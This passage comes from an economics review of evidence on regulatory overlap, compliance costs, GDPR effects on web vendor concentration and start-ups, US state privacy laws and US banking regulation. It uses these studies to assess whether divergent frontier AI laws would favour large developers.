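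In the 2022 draft of the paper, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) report that when a company's score rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary, its overhead costs rose the next year by about 1 percent of its assets, and its productivity and profitability fell slightly. In its industry, 0.67 fewer companies went public, and the number of competitors leaving rose by 8.6 percent. Overall, the company had 6.1 fewer competitors. The median company had 26 competitors, but some had well over a hundred, so a loss of 6.1 is proportionally much larger in some industries than in others.

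That draft counted a competitor as having "left" if it was still trading but no longer sold similar products, so the figure measures companies that changed their business rather than failed. The published version adds that overlap makes small firms in particular more likely to exit. The entry figures include private start-ups only once they join the stock market, so the study can't count those that never list.

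Kalmenovitz and colleagues also asked whether the cost of overlap comes from redundancy, where two agencies require the same thing, or from inconsistency, where they require different things. They reasoned that agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other. Companies suffered less from overlap if agencies mostly handled those companies' topics jointly, and the published paper concludes that inconsistency matters more than redundancy.

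The overhead figures in the draft support a weaker version of that conclusion. The estimated effect of overlap was 0.545 on average and about a fifth lower, at 0.432, for companies whose topics are mostly handled jointly by agencies. Those companies still face some single-agency documents, so the comparison probably understates the cost of inconsistency. Even so, redundancy could still be expensive.

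Their idea of inconsistency is also milder than the word suggests. One of their examples is a company that must report pollution in metric units to one agency and in imperial units to another. The company can satisfy both requirements, so they duplicate each other rather than conflict. Most differences between the frontier AI laws are of this kind, so the finding is more relevant to AI than it would be if it covered only outright contradictions.

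It is less certain that overlap caused the harm. According to a 2026 summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, the published version covers 60,573 company-years, and the results held up when they excluded companies whose operations had changed substantially. They also matched companies to topics at random 1,000 times to check that the pattern was not due to chance. Regulators were more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into subjects outside its expertise, which suggests that at least some of the overlap is unrelated to company performance.

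But the study has no sudden change that increased overlap for some companies but not for similar ones. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for one, and found no change big enough and no group of companies exposed enough. Overlap rose sharply between 2008 and 2010, when the financial crisis put many companies in trouble. Comparing companies within the same industry and year removes the effects they shared, but a struggling company may write more in its annual report about the subjects that several agencies have just taken up.

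Federal agencies also differ from separate jurisdictions in that an AI developer can decline to sell in Illinois, but a bank can't avoid the Federal Reserve by declining to sell in its territory. The study is therefore better evidence about the cost of serving every market than about how many developers would choose to serve only one.

Regulatory overlap may also slow concentration by reducing takeovers. Iftekhar Hasan and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in overlap made a company about 21.7 percent less likely to become a takeover target (*The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). Overlap fell after Donald Trump took office in 2017, and the companies that had faced the most of it became more likely targets than their peers, although taxes and much else changed at about the same time. With fewer takeovers, large firms absorb fewer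 rivals, but start-up investors often rely on a sale to get their money back, so they may fund fewer start-ups if sales become harder.

### Evidence on compliance costs and firm size

Singla's main results are about how much rules cost and don't separately measure how the rules differ. The study covers economically significant US federal rules from 1970 to 2018, and environmental rules account for the largest share of the cost. Agencies gave exact annual costs for 400 of these rules, and a machine-learning model extracted figures for the others from their text.

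When compliance costs doubled, employment rose by 1.4 percent at large firms and fell by 1.5 percent at small ones, in comparisons within the same industry, state and year. Singla calculates that rising compliance costs explain 31 percent of the increase in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and 37 percent of the increase in markups among the top tenth of firms. (A markup is how far a firm's price exceeds its marginal cost.)

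Singla provides stronger evidence than Kalmenovitz and colleagues that compliance costs cause concentration. Small and large firms were on similar paths before costs jumped, and rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. If new technology or foreign competition had been responsible, concentration might well have risen after the abandoned rules too.

One weakness is that large firms help choose the rules. In comments to regulators, they opposed proposals 64.5 percent of the time when only large firms were affected, but supported them 81 percent of the time when small firms were affected too. Some rules may therefore result from large firms' growing power as well as cause it.

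The 31 and 37 percent figures are also more speculative than the comparisons behind them. Singla multiplied the estimated effect by the total rise in costs over the period, then divided the result by the actual rise in concentration or markups. This assumes that an effect estimated from differences between firms and industries also holds for the whole economy over several decades. The index covers only listed companies, and the analysis leaves out finance and utilities. The figures make it plausible that compliance costs contributed substantially to market power, but they can't show what share came from divergence.

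Singla puts the average cost at $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large ones. This gap is weak evidence that small firms spend more per employee, because Singla divided the cost of each rule equally among the workplaces it covered. A workplace with ten employees is therefore assigned the same cost as one with a thousand, so its cost per employee is a hundred times higher.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured what firms pay their own staff to do compliance work. They identified 829 regulatory tasks among 19,636 job task descriptions, then applied these to a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance by their narrow measure, and 3.33 percent by a broad one that included taxes. At the average wage in their sample, that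 is roughly $600 to $1,500 per employee, several times less than Singla's figures. These wage figures exclude equipment and buildings, which explains part of the gap, but the gap is wide enough that neither estimate should be treated as precise.

Trebbi and Zhang also found a different pattern by firm size, with compliance taking the largest share of wages at firms with about 500 employees. That share was 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest, and they kept both figures in the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies*. Many rules exempt small firms, while large firms can hand the work to specialists. A growing company may therefore lose its exemptions before it is big enough to use specialists efficiently, at about the size where it might begin to challenge the incumbents.

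This is good evidence about who pays, but Trebbi and colleagues did not test whether compliance costs reduced the number of mid-sized firms. The smallest firms may also spend little because nobody inspects them and they ignore the rules, though the researchers found no sign that uneven enforcement explained the pattern. The survey covers only existing firms and misses those that closed or never opened, which is a more serious problem for studying entry. The measure also does not separately capture one-time costs, such as learning the rules and setting up compliance systems. These costs matter for entry because a newcomer has to raise the money for them before it has any customers, while an incumbent has already paid them.

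## What the GDPR did to market shares

A small supplier can comply fully and still lose business. A customer that could be punished for its supplier's mistakes has a reason to choose a large, familiar supplier, because it can't easily tell a careful small firm from a careless one. This second mechanism differs from the fixed-cost model, in which small firms disappear because they cannot afford to comply.

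The best evidence comes from the GDPR, which the EU passed in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It covers the personal data of people in the EU, including data that foreign companies collect when selling to them. Companies may collect only the data they need and must have a legal basis for using it, such as the person's consent. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

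Websites have particular reason to worry about their vendors. A typical news site hires vendors to sell its advertising, count its visitors and host its videos, and many of them receive data about its readers. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that a website must tell its users who receives their data and make sure that its vendors obey the law. It may also share responsibility for a vendor's violation, and users can sue it for damages. Each additional vendor therefore adds some legal risk, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong.

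### How websites changed their vendors

A visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly when a page loads, so researchers can see which vendors a website uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) took the 2,000 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU countries, the United States, Canada and the world, which left 27,303 after they removed duplicates and sites that never loaded. Their software opened each homepage 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made it look like a visitor in France, and recorded every outside company the page contacted. The first scan, in the two days before the enforcement deadline, found more than 375,000 ties between websites and vendors.

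One week after the GDPR deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15 percent from 14.5. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so most sites had apparently waited until the last moment. The timing also makes it hard to attribute the drop to anything other than the GDPR.

Johnson and colleagues then calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index from each vendor's share of all the ties. The index rose by 17 percent because websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. It would not have changed if every vendor had lost the same proportion of its websites.

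| Type of vendor | Index before the deadline | Index one week after | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17 percent rise is small in absolute terms. The index went from 146, the level that 68 equal-sized vendors would produce, to 171, the level for 58. The index also treats all vendors as competitors, although a video host can't replace an advertising exchange. The rise in audience measurement is smaller in percentage terms but arguably more serious, because that market was already highly concentrated and its index rose by 239 points in a week. US agencies would presume a merger with that effect to be illegal.

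Google and Facebook account for the overall increase. Google's share of all ties rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Without these two companies, the index would have fallen by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and dropped only one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Sites that made the same choice between Facebook and another social media vendor kept Facebook 87.2 percent of the time.

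Google and Facebook still lost websites. Facebook was present on 49.8 percent of the sites before the deadline and 45.0 percent a week later, but its rivals on the whole lost more. The study counts the websites each vendor serves and has no data on prices or payments, so it can't show whether Google or Facebook gained power to charge more.

### Legal risk or better products

These results fit the second mechanism better than the fixed-cost model. If compliance costs had forced small vendors to close, many would have vanished from the European web, but hardly any did. The largest vendor to disappear completely from sites with mostly EU users had served only 101 of those sites. The small vendors stayed in business but lost websites as customers.

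Legal risk also seems to have influenced which vendors websites dropped. Concentration rose by 19.3 percent among vendors that probably handled personal data, compared with 5.6 percent among those that probably did not. A smaller difference remained when the researchers left out advertising vendors. In 2018, Google and Facebook declined to join the industry's common system for passing on users' consent choices. Most websites kept using them even though this meant sending each company a separate signal.

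A website that has to choose three of its ten vendors will tend to keep the three most useful, even if all ten are equally safe. Johnson and colleagues say that large vendors may have had better products. Large vendors may also have complied better, or drawn regulators' attention away from the websites that used them. The data can't separate these explanations. The difference matters to a small AI developer because a certificate or an audit could address doubts about its compliance but wouldn't make up for an inferior product.

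Economists had expected consent requests to favour large companies for a different reason, but it doesn't explain what happened in 2018. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker argued in 2015 that people would more readily consent to a large firm that they use for many things than to a series of small ones. A website that had to list its vendors might also prefer names its readers would recognise. However, the index rose by about 25 points both on sites that used a consent tool and on sites that did not. In an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular EU websites, none listed its vendors in the first consent notice, so few readers would have seen the names. Consent may still matter for competition among the websites themselves, because later work by Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver suggests that smaller sites obtain it less often.

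### The rebound

By December 2018 the average website had as many vendors as before the deadline, and overall concentration was back to its old level. The main exception was advertising, where websites still used 6.3 percent fewer vendors than before and concentration was 6.3 percent higher.

Regulators barely enforced the GDPR in this industry during 2018. They published critical reports but issued no fines until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The simplest reading of the rebound is that the GDPR caused a brief shock from which competition recovered, but websites may have cut vendors in May out of fear and added them again once nothing happened. If so, the rebound shows the effect of an unenforced law, and consistent enforcement might have kept the market concentrated.

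Two later episodes support the enforcement explanation. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry tightened its consent system, and in spring 2021 the French authority set a deadline for websites to comply. Johnson and colleagues found that both times websites cut vendors and concentration rose. The explanation is also consistent with the increase lasting longest in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely.

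Vendor use had been growing by about 6 percent a year before the GDPR. If that growth had continued, it would explain about a fifth of the rebound in vendor use. The spread of consent tools explains less than 2 percent. Only a third of the vendor ties that websites cut in the first week had returned by December, so most of the recovery came from websites trying existing vendors that they hadn't used before. Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group of websites unaffected by the GDPR, and they are more confident about the first week than about the following six months.

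### A second study of the same market

Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They had a year of data from before the deadline, so they could estimate the existing trend, which Johnson and colleagues could not do with a single early scan. They also found that websites used fewer vendors and that the market became more concentrated. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost proportionally less and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

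Their data show what an American visitor's browser would have contacted, so they mostly capture changes that websites made for people the GDPR does not protect. Google's gain appears in these data too, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of how Johnson and colleagues collected theirs. Even websites outside the EU with mostly non-European audiences made small cuts, which is a modest example of the Brussels effect.

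The two studies differ on which websites changed most. Peukert and colleagues found the largest changes among less popular sites, and suggest that the law hit small organisations hardest. Johnson and colleagues found larger cuts in vendors on popular sites, which had more to cut. Their sample contained only leading sites, so it may have missed small sites that struggled.

The two studies agree more closely on duration. In Peukert and colleagues' data, growth in outside vendors resumed its long-term pace after the initial drop, but the use of third-party cookies, the small files that let a vendor recognise the same person across websites, stayed lower. In both studies, the lasting effects were therefore in the areas with the most personal data and regulatory attention.

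### Profits and firm size

Compliance costs may also have weakened small firms in other industries. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) examined 276,638 patent-holding companies outside the EU between 2011 and 2020. They compared industries that sold a large share of their output to European consumers with industries that sold a small share, before and after 2018. They found no significant effect on profits or sales across all the companies. But in information and communication technology, profits fell by 2.1 percent in the more exposed industries, while sales held steady.

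Higher costs therefore explain the lower profits better than lost customers do. The more exposed technology companies reported over 20% more in non-recurring expenses, but no increase in ordinary operating costs. From 2019, the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant. This looks like a one-time cost of adapting, the kind that burdens newcomers most.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), an earlier version of the research, reported a much larger effect, with profits falling by 8 percent on average and by almost twice as much at small technology companies. The published version is the better guide because it uses a narrower measure of exposure, leaves out EU companies and controls for economic conditions in Europe. The difference between the versions shows how much these estimates depend on the choice of comparison.

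The published result on firm size also depends on how size is measured. Frey and Presidente found that small companies did worse when size was measured by employees or assets, but not by sales. They acknowledge that their database contains too few small and unproductive firms to settle the question.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence of how companies changed their behaviour. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the American firms and did 15 percent less computing.

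The researchers used these changes to estimate how much the law raised the cost of data, by calculating what price increase would have led firms to cut back as they did. In their February 2026 revision, they estimate an increase of 22 percent on average and 28 percent for software firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, depending on the industry, because data accounts for less than a quarter of firms' combined spending on data and computing, and both are a small part of most businesses' costs.

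Larger firms faced smaller increases in the price of data, which supports the claim that the GDPR favoured large firms. But a 0.6 percent increase in production costs, even if it fell entirely on small firms, would put few of them out of business. The estimate covers only costs that vary with production, so it omits the fixed costs that matter most for entry. It also excludes multinationals, the firms most exposed to several countries' laws. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If those figures are roughly right, much of the cost grows with company size rather than being fixed.

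### New companies

The effects on new companies appear larger. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, Johnson's later review of the literature, describes a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman that compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States. After the enforcement deadline, the number of deals for EU technology companies fell by 26 percent relative to the American trend. The drop was largest for early-stage companies, companies that relied on data and companies that sold to consumers. If some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, the American figures would have risen and the comparison would overstate the fall in EU deals.

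The review also covers work by Janssen and colleagues, who found that more Android apps left Google's store after the deadline and fewer new ones arrived. They compared the store before and after the law without a control group, though they also surveyed German developers about their reasons. The number of apps is also a poor measure of the number of companies, since a developer may withdraw five neglected apps that aren't worth updating and stay in business with a sixth.

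Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum made a better comparison, between the sectors that the UK's data protection authority investigated most and other sectors. In the most investigated sectors, market entry fell by 12 percent and exit rose by 13 percent, relative to the others. This connects the loss of firms to enforcement and not just to the law's existence, although a regulator may well choose to investigate sectors that already have problems.

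None of these studies measures market shares. A 26 percent fall in deals doesn't imply any particular change in concentration, because most start-ups would never have challenged the leading firms.

### Evidence that concentration fell

Literature reviews tend to conclude that the GDPR harmed competition. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reached that conclusion from 31 studies, and Pinto, Sokol and Zhu (2024) concluded more cautiously that privacy laws can undermine competition. But Johnson's review bases its finding that concentration rose on just two studies, both of vendors that serve websites.

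Yang and Liu (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found the opposite in the social media market. Using two statistical methods, they estimate that the GDPR significantly reduced market concentration in the EU between 2015 and 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies than on small ones. After 2020 the effect was very weak.

The main difficulty is that Yang's doctoral thesis, *Reciprocal interplay between personal data protection under the GDPR and market concentration* (2025), dates the decline from 2015, a year before the EU passed the GDPR and three years before enforcement began. The thesis suggests that companies were reacting to published drafts and votes. That is possible for a company like Facebook, which could anticipate the law, but most websites changed nothing until the final week before enforcement. The decline may have had other causes, such as the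 arrival of new social networks.

Yang and Liu's result could be right and still be consistent with the website studies. In those studies, Facebook's share depends on how many sites embed its tools, and a site that embeds them may be liable for what Facebook does with the data. A person who opens a social media account takes on no legal liability, so they have no reason to prefer a large network for legal safety. The GDPR could have pushed websites towards the biggest vendors while restricting the data that made the biggest networks attractive to advertisers.

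For AI, this suggests that customers' reactions depend on who is liable. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place duties on developers, so a company that buys access to a model has little legal reason to avoid a small developer. Rules on particular uses can place duties on the customer instead. New York City, for example, makes employers responsible for checking their hiring software for bias, and an employer worried about that duty may well choose a familiar vendor to reassure its lawyers.

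### One law in place of many

The larger problem with the analogy is that the GDPR made European rules more alike by giving every country the same text and the same maximum fine. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had to write into national law in its own way. Under the directive, maximum fines ranged from €12,000 in some countries to €600,000 in others. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) also describes considerable differences in the position of national data protection authorities.

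The GDPR made data protection rules within the EU both stricter and more uniform. Suppose the common text saved a small vendor €1 million in legal work across several countries, while the stricter duties cost it €3 million. A before-and-after study would find only the net cost of €2 million, which understates the cost of strictness and doesn't reveal the savings from having one law. A rise in concentration under these conditions is reasonable evidence that strict rules can cause concentration, but it isn't evidence that divergent rules do.

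The GDPR did create a new difference between laws for companies outside the EU, since an American firm with some European customers now faced a much stricter law in the EU than at home. But the firm's costs would also have risen if the United States had adopted the same law, so the losses that Frey and Presidente found among non-European firms combine the effect of stricter rules with the effect of differing rules.

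A few findings bear on divergence, some of them because the EU harmonised the text of its privacy law without fully harmonising its enforcement. Each country has its own authority, and 21 of 30 said in a European survey that they lacked sufficient resources. By September 2022, Spain had issued 496 fines and Germany 115. A company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the authority where it has its headquarters, but others can still intervene. France fined Google and Meta under its national privacy law even though both have their European headquarters in Ireland.

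Several studies in Johnson's review found that the GDPR's effects varied with how strict companies believed their national regulator to be. The measure of strictness comes from a 2008 survey, which ranked Germany and Sweden as the strictest and Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. The pattern was weak for websites. Sites with stricter regulators cut slightly fewer vendors at first and restored fewer later, but the difference in the initial cut was not statistically significant after Johnson and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. These results show that one law can work as several different sets of rules in practice. But they compare strict regulators with lenient ones and do not measure the extra cost of answering to both.

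### Firms with few customers in a regime

A clearer finding is that websites with a small share of EU users cut about twice as many vendors for their European visitors as websites with a large share. Websites with no EU users cut fewer than those with a few.

Johnson and colleagues suspect the cause is how the GDPR sets fines. Two companies with €1 billion each in worldwide revenue would both face a maximum fine of €40 million. If one earns €950 million in the EU, the fine could take about 4 percent of its EU revenue. If the other earns €50 million there, the fine could take 80 percent. The second company has much less to gain from European data and just as much to lose, so it is likely to be more cautious.

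This matters for divergence because a developer that sells in many jurisdictions will make only a small share of its sales in most of them. If each jurisdiction bases fines on worldwide revenue, the developer risks a large penalty for entering even a small market. It may comply strictly, as these websites did, or stay out of the market. A small company has even more reason to stay out, because the GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million for any firm with less than €500 million in annual revenue. That is two years' sales for a start-up with €10 million in revenue. Most GDPR fines have been €10,000 or less, but an investor may judge the risk by the maximum.

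Few websites responded to the GDPR by blocking European visitors. Johnson and colleagues found only 42 in their sample that did, though the sample consisted mainly of sites with large European audiences. Another researcher compiled a list of 1,361 blocking sites. The *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times* were among the sites that blocked Europeans, but they probably lost little revenue by doing so because their readers are mostly local. A frontier developer would find it much harder to give up a market the size of the EU.

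Jia, Jin and Wagman found that foreign investment in EU technology ventures fell by more than local investment after the GDPR, which they attribute to foreign investors' greater uncertainty about an unfamiliar law. If they are right, differences between countries' rules make it harder for start-ups to raise money abroad even when they sell in only one country, because foreign investors live under different rules and may misjudge the risk.

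Rules on moving data abroad are a test of what happens when regimes accept each other's protections. The GDPR lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose laws the European Commission considers adequate. Ferracane and colleagues, whose work Johnson's review cites, found that these adequacy decisions were associated with a 6 to 14 percent increase in digital trade, mainly because of two arrangements with the United States. The EU's highest court struck down the second arrangement in 2020. In May 2023 Meta received a €1.2 billion fine, then the largest under the GDPR, for processing European users' data in the United States. Four national regulators also ruled against Google's website analytics product. These conflicts hurt the two companies that had gained the most market share in 2018, so incompatible rules do not always help the largest firms.

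### The American patchwork

US state privacy laws more closely resemble the divergence that worries AI developers. Congress has not passed a general privacy law, but nine states had passed comprehensive ones by June 2023, and more have done so since. *The State of Privacy* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants a single federal law, describes state laws that share broad aims but differ in their definitions, scope and enforcement.

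ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* models 50 separate state laws and estimates that complying with other states' laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. ITIF's summary, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), applies the same model to California's law alone and estimates a cost of $78 billion a year, including $32 billion for businesses in other states.

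These figures are projections, and they include much of the cost of meeting strict rules. A business in Ohio that serves Californians would pay to meet California's standard even if no other state had a privacy law. A company that can build one system to the strictest state's standard might also pay far less than projected.

Small businesses would bear about a fifth of the projected cost, but that doesn't show that large firms would gain, either. The burden would be disproportionate only if small businesses made less than a fifth of the affected sales.

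No published study seems to have tracked market shares as the state laws multiplied. One should be possible because the states adopted their laws at different times, giving researchers the comparison group that the GDPR studies lacked. They could compare firms with customers in many states to similar firms with customers in few, and check whether small competitors disappeared faster from the first group as each new law took effect. To isolate the effect of divergence between laws, they would also need to separate states that copied an existing law from states that wrote a new one.

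## Financial regulation: compliance costs and territorial barriers

American banking provides evidence on both sides. The costs of complying with its many rules fall more heavily on small banks. But for most of the twentieth century, state laws also kept thousands of small banks in business by stopping banks from opening branches in other states.

### What banks spend on compliance

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, surveys community banks every year. These are small, mostly local banks, usually defined as having less than $10 billion in assets. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) used answers from 469 of them to compare compliance spending with noninterest expenses, which are all of a bank's expenses except interest. In 2014, banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7 percent of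 their noninterest expenses. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9 percent.

These figures imply that compliance is only partly a fixed cost. The larger banks spent 11 times as much on compliance as the smallest banks, while their total noninterest expenses were roughly 33 times as large. If the cost had been entirely fixed, the larger banks would have spent the same $163,800 as the smallest, or about 0.3 percent of their expenses.

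The St. Louis Fed economists checked confidential supervisory ratings of each bank's management and found no sign that large banks spent proportionally less because they complied less carefully. They were more worried that small banks might exaggerate their costs, or that the banks that answered might be unusual. They also left out banks that reported no compliance spending, which may have raised the averages.

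The gap was narrower over a longer period. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* puts the 2014 to 2016 averages at nearly 10 percent for the smallest banks and just over 5 percent for the largest group.

*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) extended the comparison to ten years of CSBS surveys. Siems, the association's chief economist, divided each year's respondents into four equal groups by assets. The table shows the range of yearly averages for the smallest and largest groups.

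| Type of expense | Share due to compliance, smallest banks | Share due to compliance, largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |

The smallest banks reported a higher share for every type of expense in every year, although the difference in legal costs was statistically significant only in 2017. The gap is widest in consulting, probably because a bank with few employees has to hire outsiders for work that a larger bank's own staff can do.

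The survey is limited as evidence about concentration. Only about a tenth of banks respond, and they estimate the percentages themselves. The "largest" group starts at $441 million in assets in 2015 and $922 million in 2024, so Siems compares small banks with medium-sized ones and has no data on the giants. The number of US commercial banks fell from 5,338 to 3,914 over the same years, but Siems leaves open whether compliance costs caused any of the decline.

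A simulation by Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt, described on the economics blog Money and Banking (2016), gives a rough idea of how these costs affect profits. At a typical bank with less than $50 million in assets, hiring one more person would lower the annual return on assets by 0.23 percentage points. The median return at such banks was 0.61 percent, so one compliance officer would cost more than a third of the profit. A 2014 survey of about 200 community banks found that the median number of compliance staff had risen from one to two since July 2010.

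Banks in every state face largely the same federal rules, so these costs mostly reflect how strict and extensive those rules are. They show that a compliance burden can be several times heavier for a small firm than for a larger one, but they would be much the same if the states had no banking laws of their own.

### The Dodd-Frank Act and the decline of small banks

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, in July 2010. Many of its rules exempt banks with less than $10 billion in assets, but critics still blamed it for driving out small banks. In *The State and Fate of Community Banking*, Lux and Greene (2015) found that community banks' share of US banking assets fell almost twice as fast after mid-2010 as in the previous four years.

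*Size Matters* (2015), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, accused the paper of ignoring contrary evidence and said that bank lobbyists were already passing it around. The paper's comparison period, the four years before mid-2010, also included the worst of the financial crisis, so it is a poor guide to how fast small banks would have lost ground in normal times.

The change is smaller when measured over a longer period. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, the number of banks with less than $100 million in assets fell from 13,000 in 1985 to 2,625 in 2010, and to under 1,900 by 2014. That is a decline of about 6 percent a year before the act and about 8 percent a year after it. Some banks left the count because they grew past $100 million.

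The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Performance of Community Banks Over Time* (2016) makes the strongest case that community banks were already declining before Dodd-Frank. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets held about 50 percent of all loans in 1994 and about 80 percent in 2015, and most of that increase happened before 2008. Well over half of the smallest banks that left the industry merged with another community bank. The council advised the president who signed Dodd-Frank, so it had a reason to defend the act, but that doesn't change when the increase happened.

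Investors nearly stopped founding banks after the financial crisis. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik 2015) reports that the number of independent banks fell by 836, or 14 percent, between 2007 and 2013. Banks closed or merged at about the usual rate, but investors founded only four from 2011 to 2013, compared with more than 100 a year between 2002 and 2008. In a simulation where new banks opened at the normal rate, the number of banks fell by only 269.

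Sunk costs would produce this pattern if new rules were responsible, since existing banks stay and new ones don't enter. One rule applied specifically to new banks. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, extended from three years to seven the period in which a new bank faces higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations.

Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate the effects of regulation from those of the weak economy. They modelled whether a bank opened in each US county in each year from 1976 to 2013, using local incomes and population, interest rates and the regulatory period. They concluded that at least 75 percent of the fall in new banks would have happened without a change in regulation. Low interest rates hurt new banks more than established ones, which still have older loans at higher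 rates. Established banks were also opening far fewer branches in new areas, although the seven-year rule didn't apply to them.

Later events count against the emphasis on interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate to 2.5 percent by 2018 and above 5 percent in 2023, but few new banks opened. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, count fewer than seven a year on average from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006. McCord and colleagues had noticed in 2015 that Adams and Gramlich's model, taken literally, predicted almost no new banks even if economic conditions returned to their 2006 level, so something else had to be involved.

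Jones and colleagues think technology was the main reason fewer new banks opened. Online banking lets a large bank serve a distant town without building a branch there, which leaves less room for a new local bank. In their model, a one-standard-deviation rise in national spending on information technology reduces the number of new banks by 88 a year. A one-standard-deviation rise in the capital that new banks start with reduces it by 57, and the same rise in the length of the Federal Register, their measure of regulation, reduces it by 34.

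Regulation matters more in this model than the paper's summary suggests. Regulators' demands partly determine how much capital a new bank needs, and the two regulatory effects together would remove about 80 banks a year, nearly as many as technology. The model also has only one observation a year. Technology spending rose for most of the period, so its estimated effect could easily include the effects of anything else that grew at the same time, such as banking rules.

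Bankers no longer rank regulation as their top concern. It fell to sixth among their external concerns in CSBS's *Net Interest Margins Bump Reg Burden as Top Community Bank Concern* (2025), and CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) again lists profit margins and deposit growth as the top two. The FDIC (2020) judged it plausible that compliance costs were one of several reasons some small banks left the industry, which seems about right. Dodd-Frank may have sped up the decline somewhat and discouraged some new banks from opening, but it can't explain a trend that began decades earlier.

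### How state borders protected small banks

Much of that earlier decline came after states and Congress lifted most limits on where banks could operate. The McFadden Act of 1927 gave states more authority over where banks could open branches. Most states kept out branches of out-of-state banks, and some restricted branching even by their own banks. In the mid-1970s, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, only 14 states allowed in-state branching and none admitted out-of-state banks. By 1990 all but five states allowed in-state branching, and all but five admitted out-of-state banks. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 then removed most of the remaining limits on interstate branching.

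McCord and colleagues report that the United States had between 12,000 and 13,000 independent banks from 1960 to 1980 and fewer than 7,000 by 2000. The five largest banks' combined national share rose from 17.2 percent in 1993 to 48.7 percent in 2008, according to the magazine Financial History (2023).

*Nationwide Branching and Its Impact on Market Structure, Quality, and Bank Performance* (Dick 2006) found that local concentration hardly changed between 1993 and 1999. Two or three banks held more than half of the deposits in a typical metropolitan market at both the start and the end of the period. Regional concentration rose as banks that had operated in separate cities combined.

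If a bank in Atlanta buys a bank in Cleveland, the country has one fewer bank, but customers in each city have as many to choose from as before. So the thousands of banks under the old rules gave most customers less choice than the national total suggests. Even after the mergers, the national market was far from highly concentrated by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Five equal banks with a combined share of 48.7 percent would add only about 474 points to the index.

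The old limits also protected badly run banks. The economists Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan argue in the Cato Institute's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* that the limits had capped the size of well-managed banks. Once a state lifted its branching limits, better banks expanded at the expense of weaker ones. Loan losses and operating costs fell sharply, and borrowers received much of the benefit through lower interest rates. The gains from admitting out-of-state banks were smaller and less certain.

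Some customers were worse off after deregulation. The trade magazine BankBeat describes an FDIC working paper by John Lynch, who found that small-business lending fell by an average of 5.4 percent in deregulated states after Riegle-Neal and stayed lower for several years. The number of small-bank branches in those states also fell.

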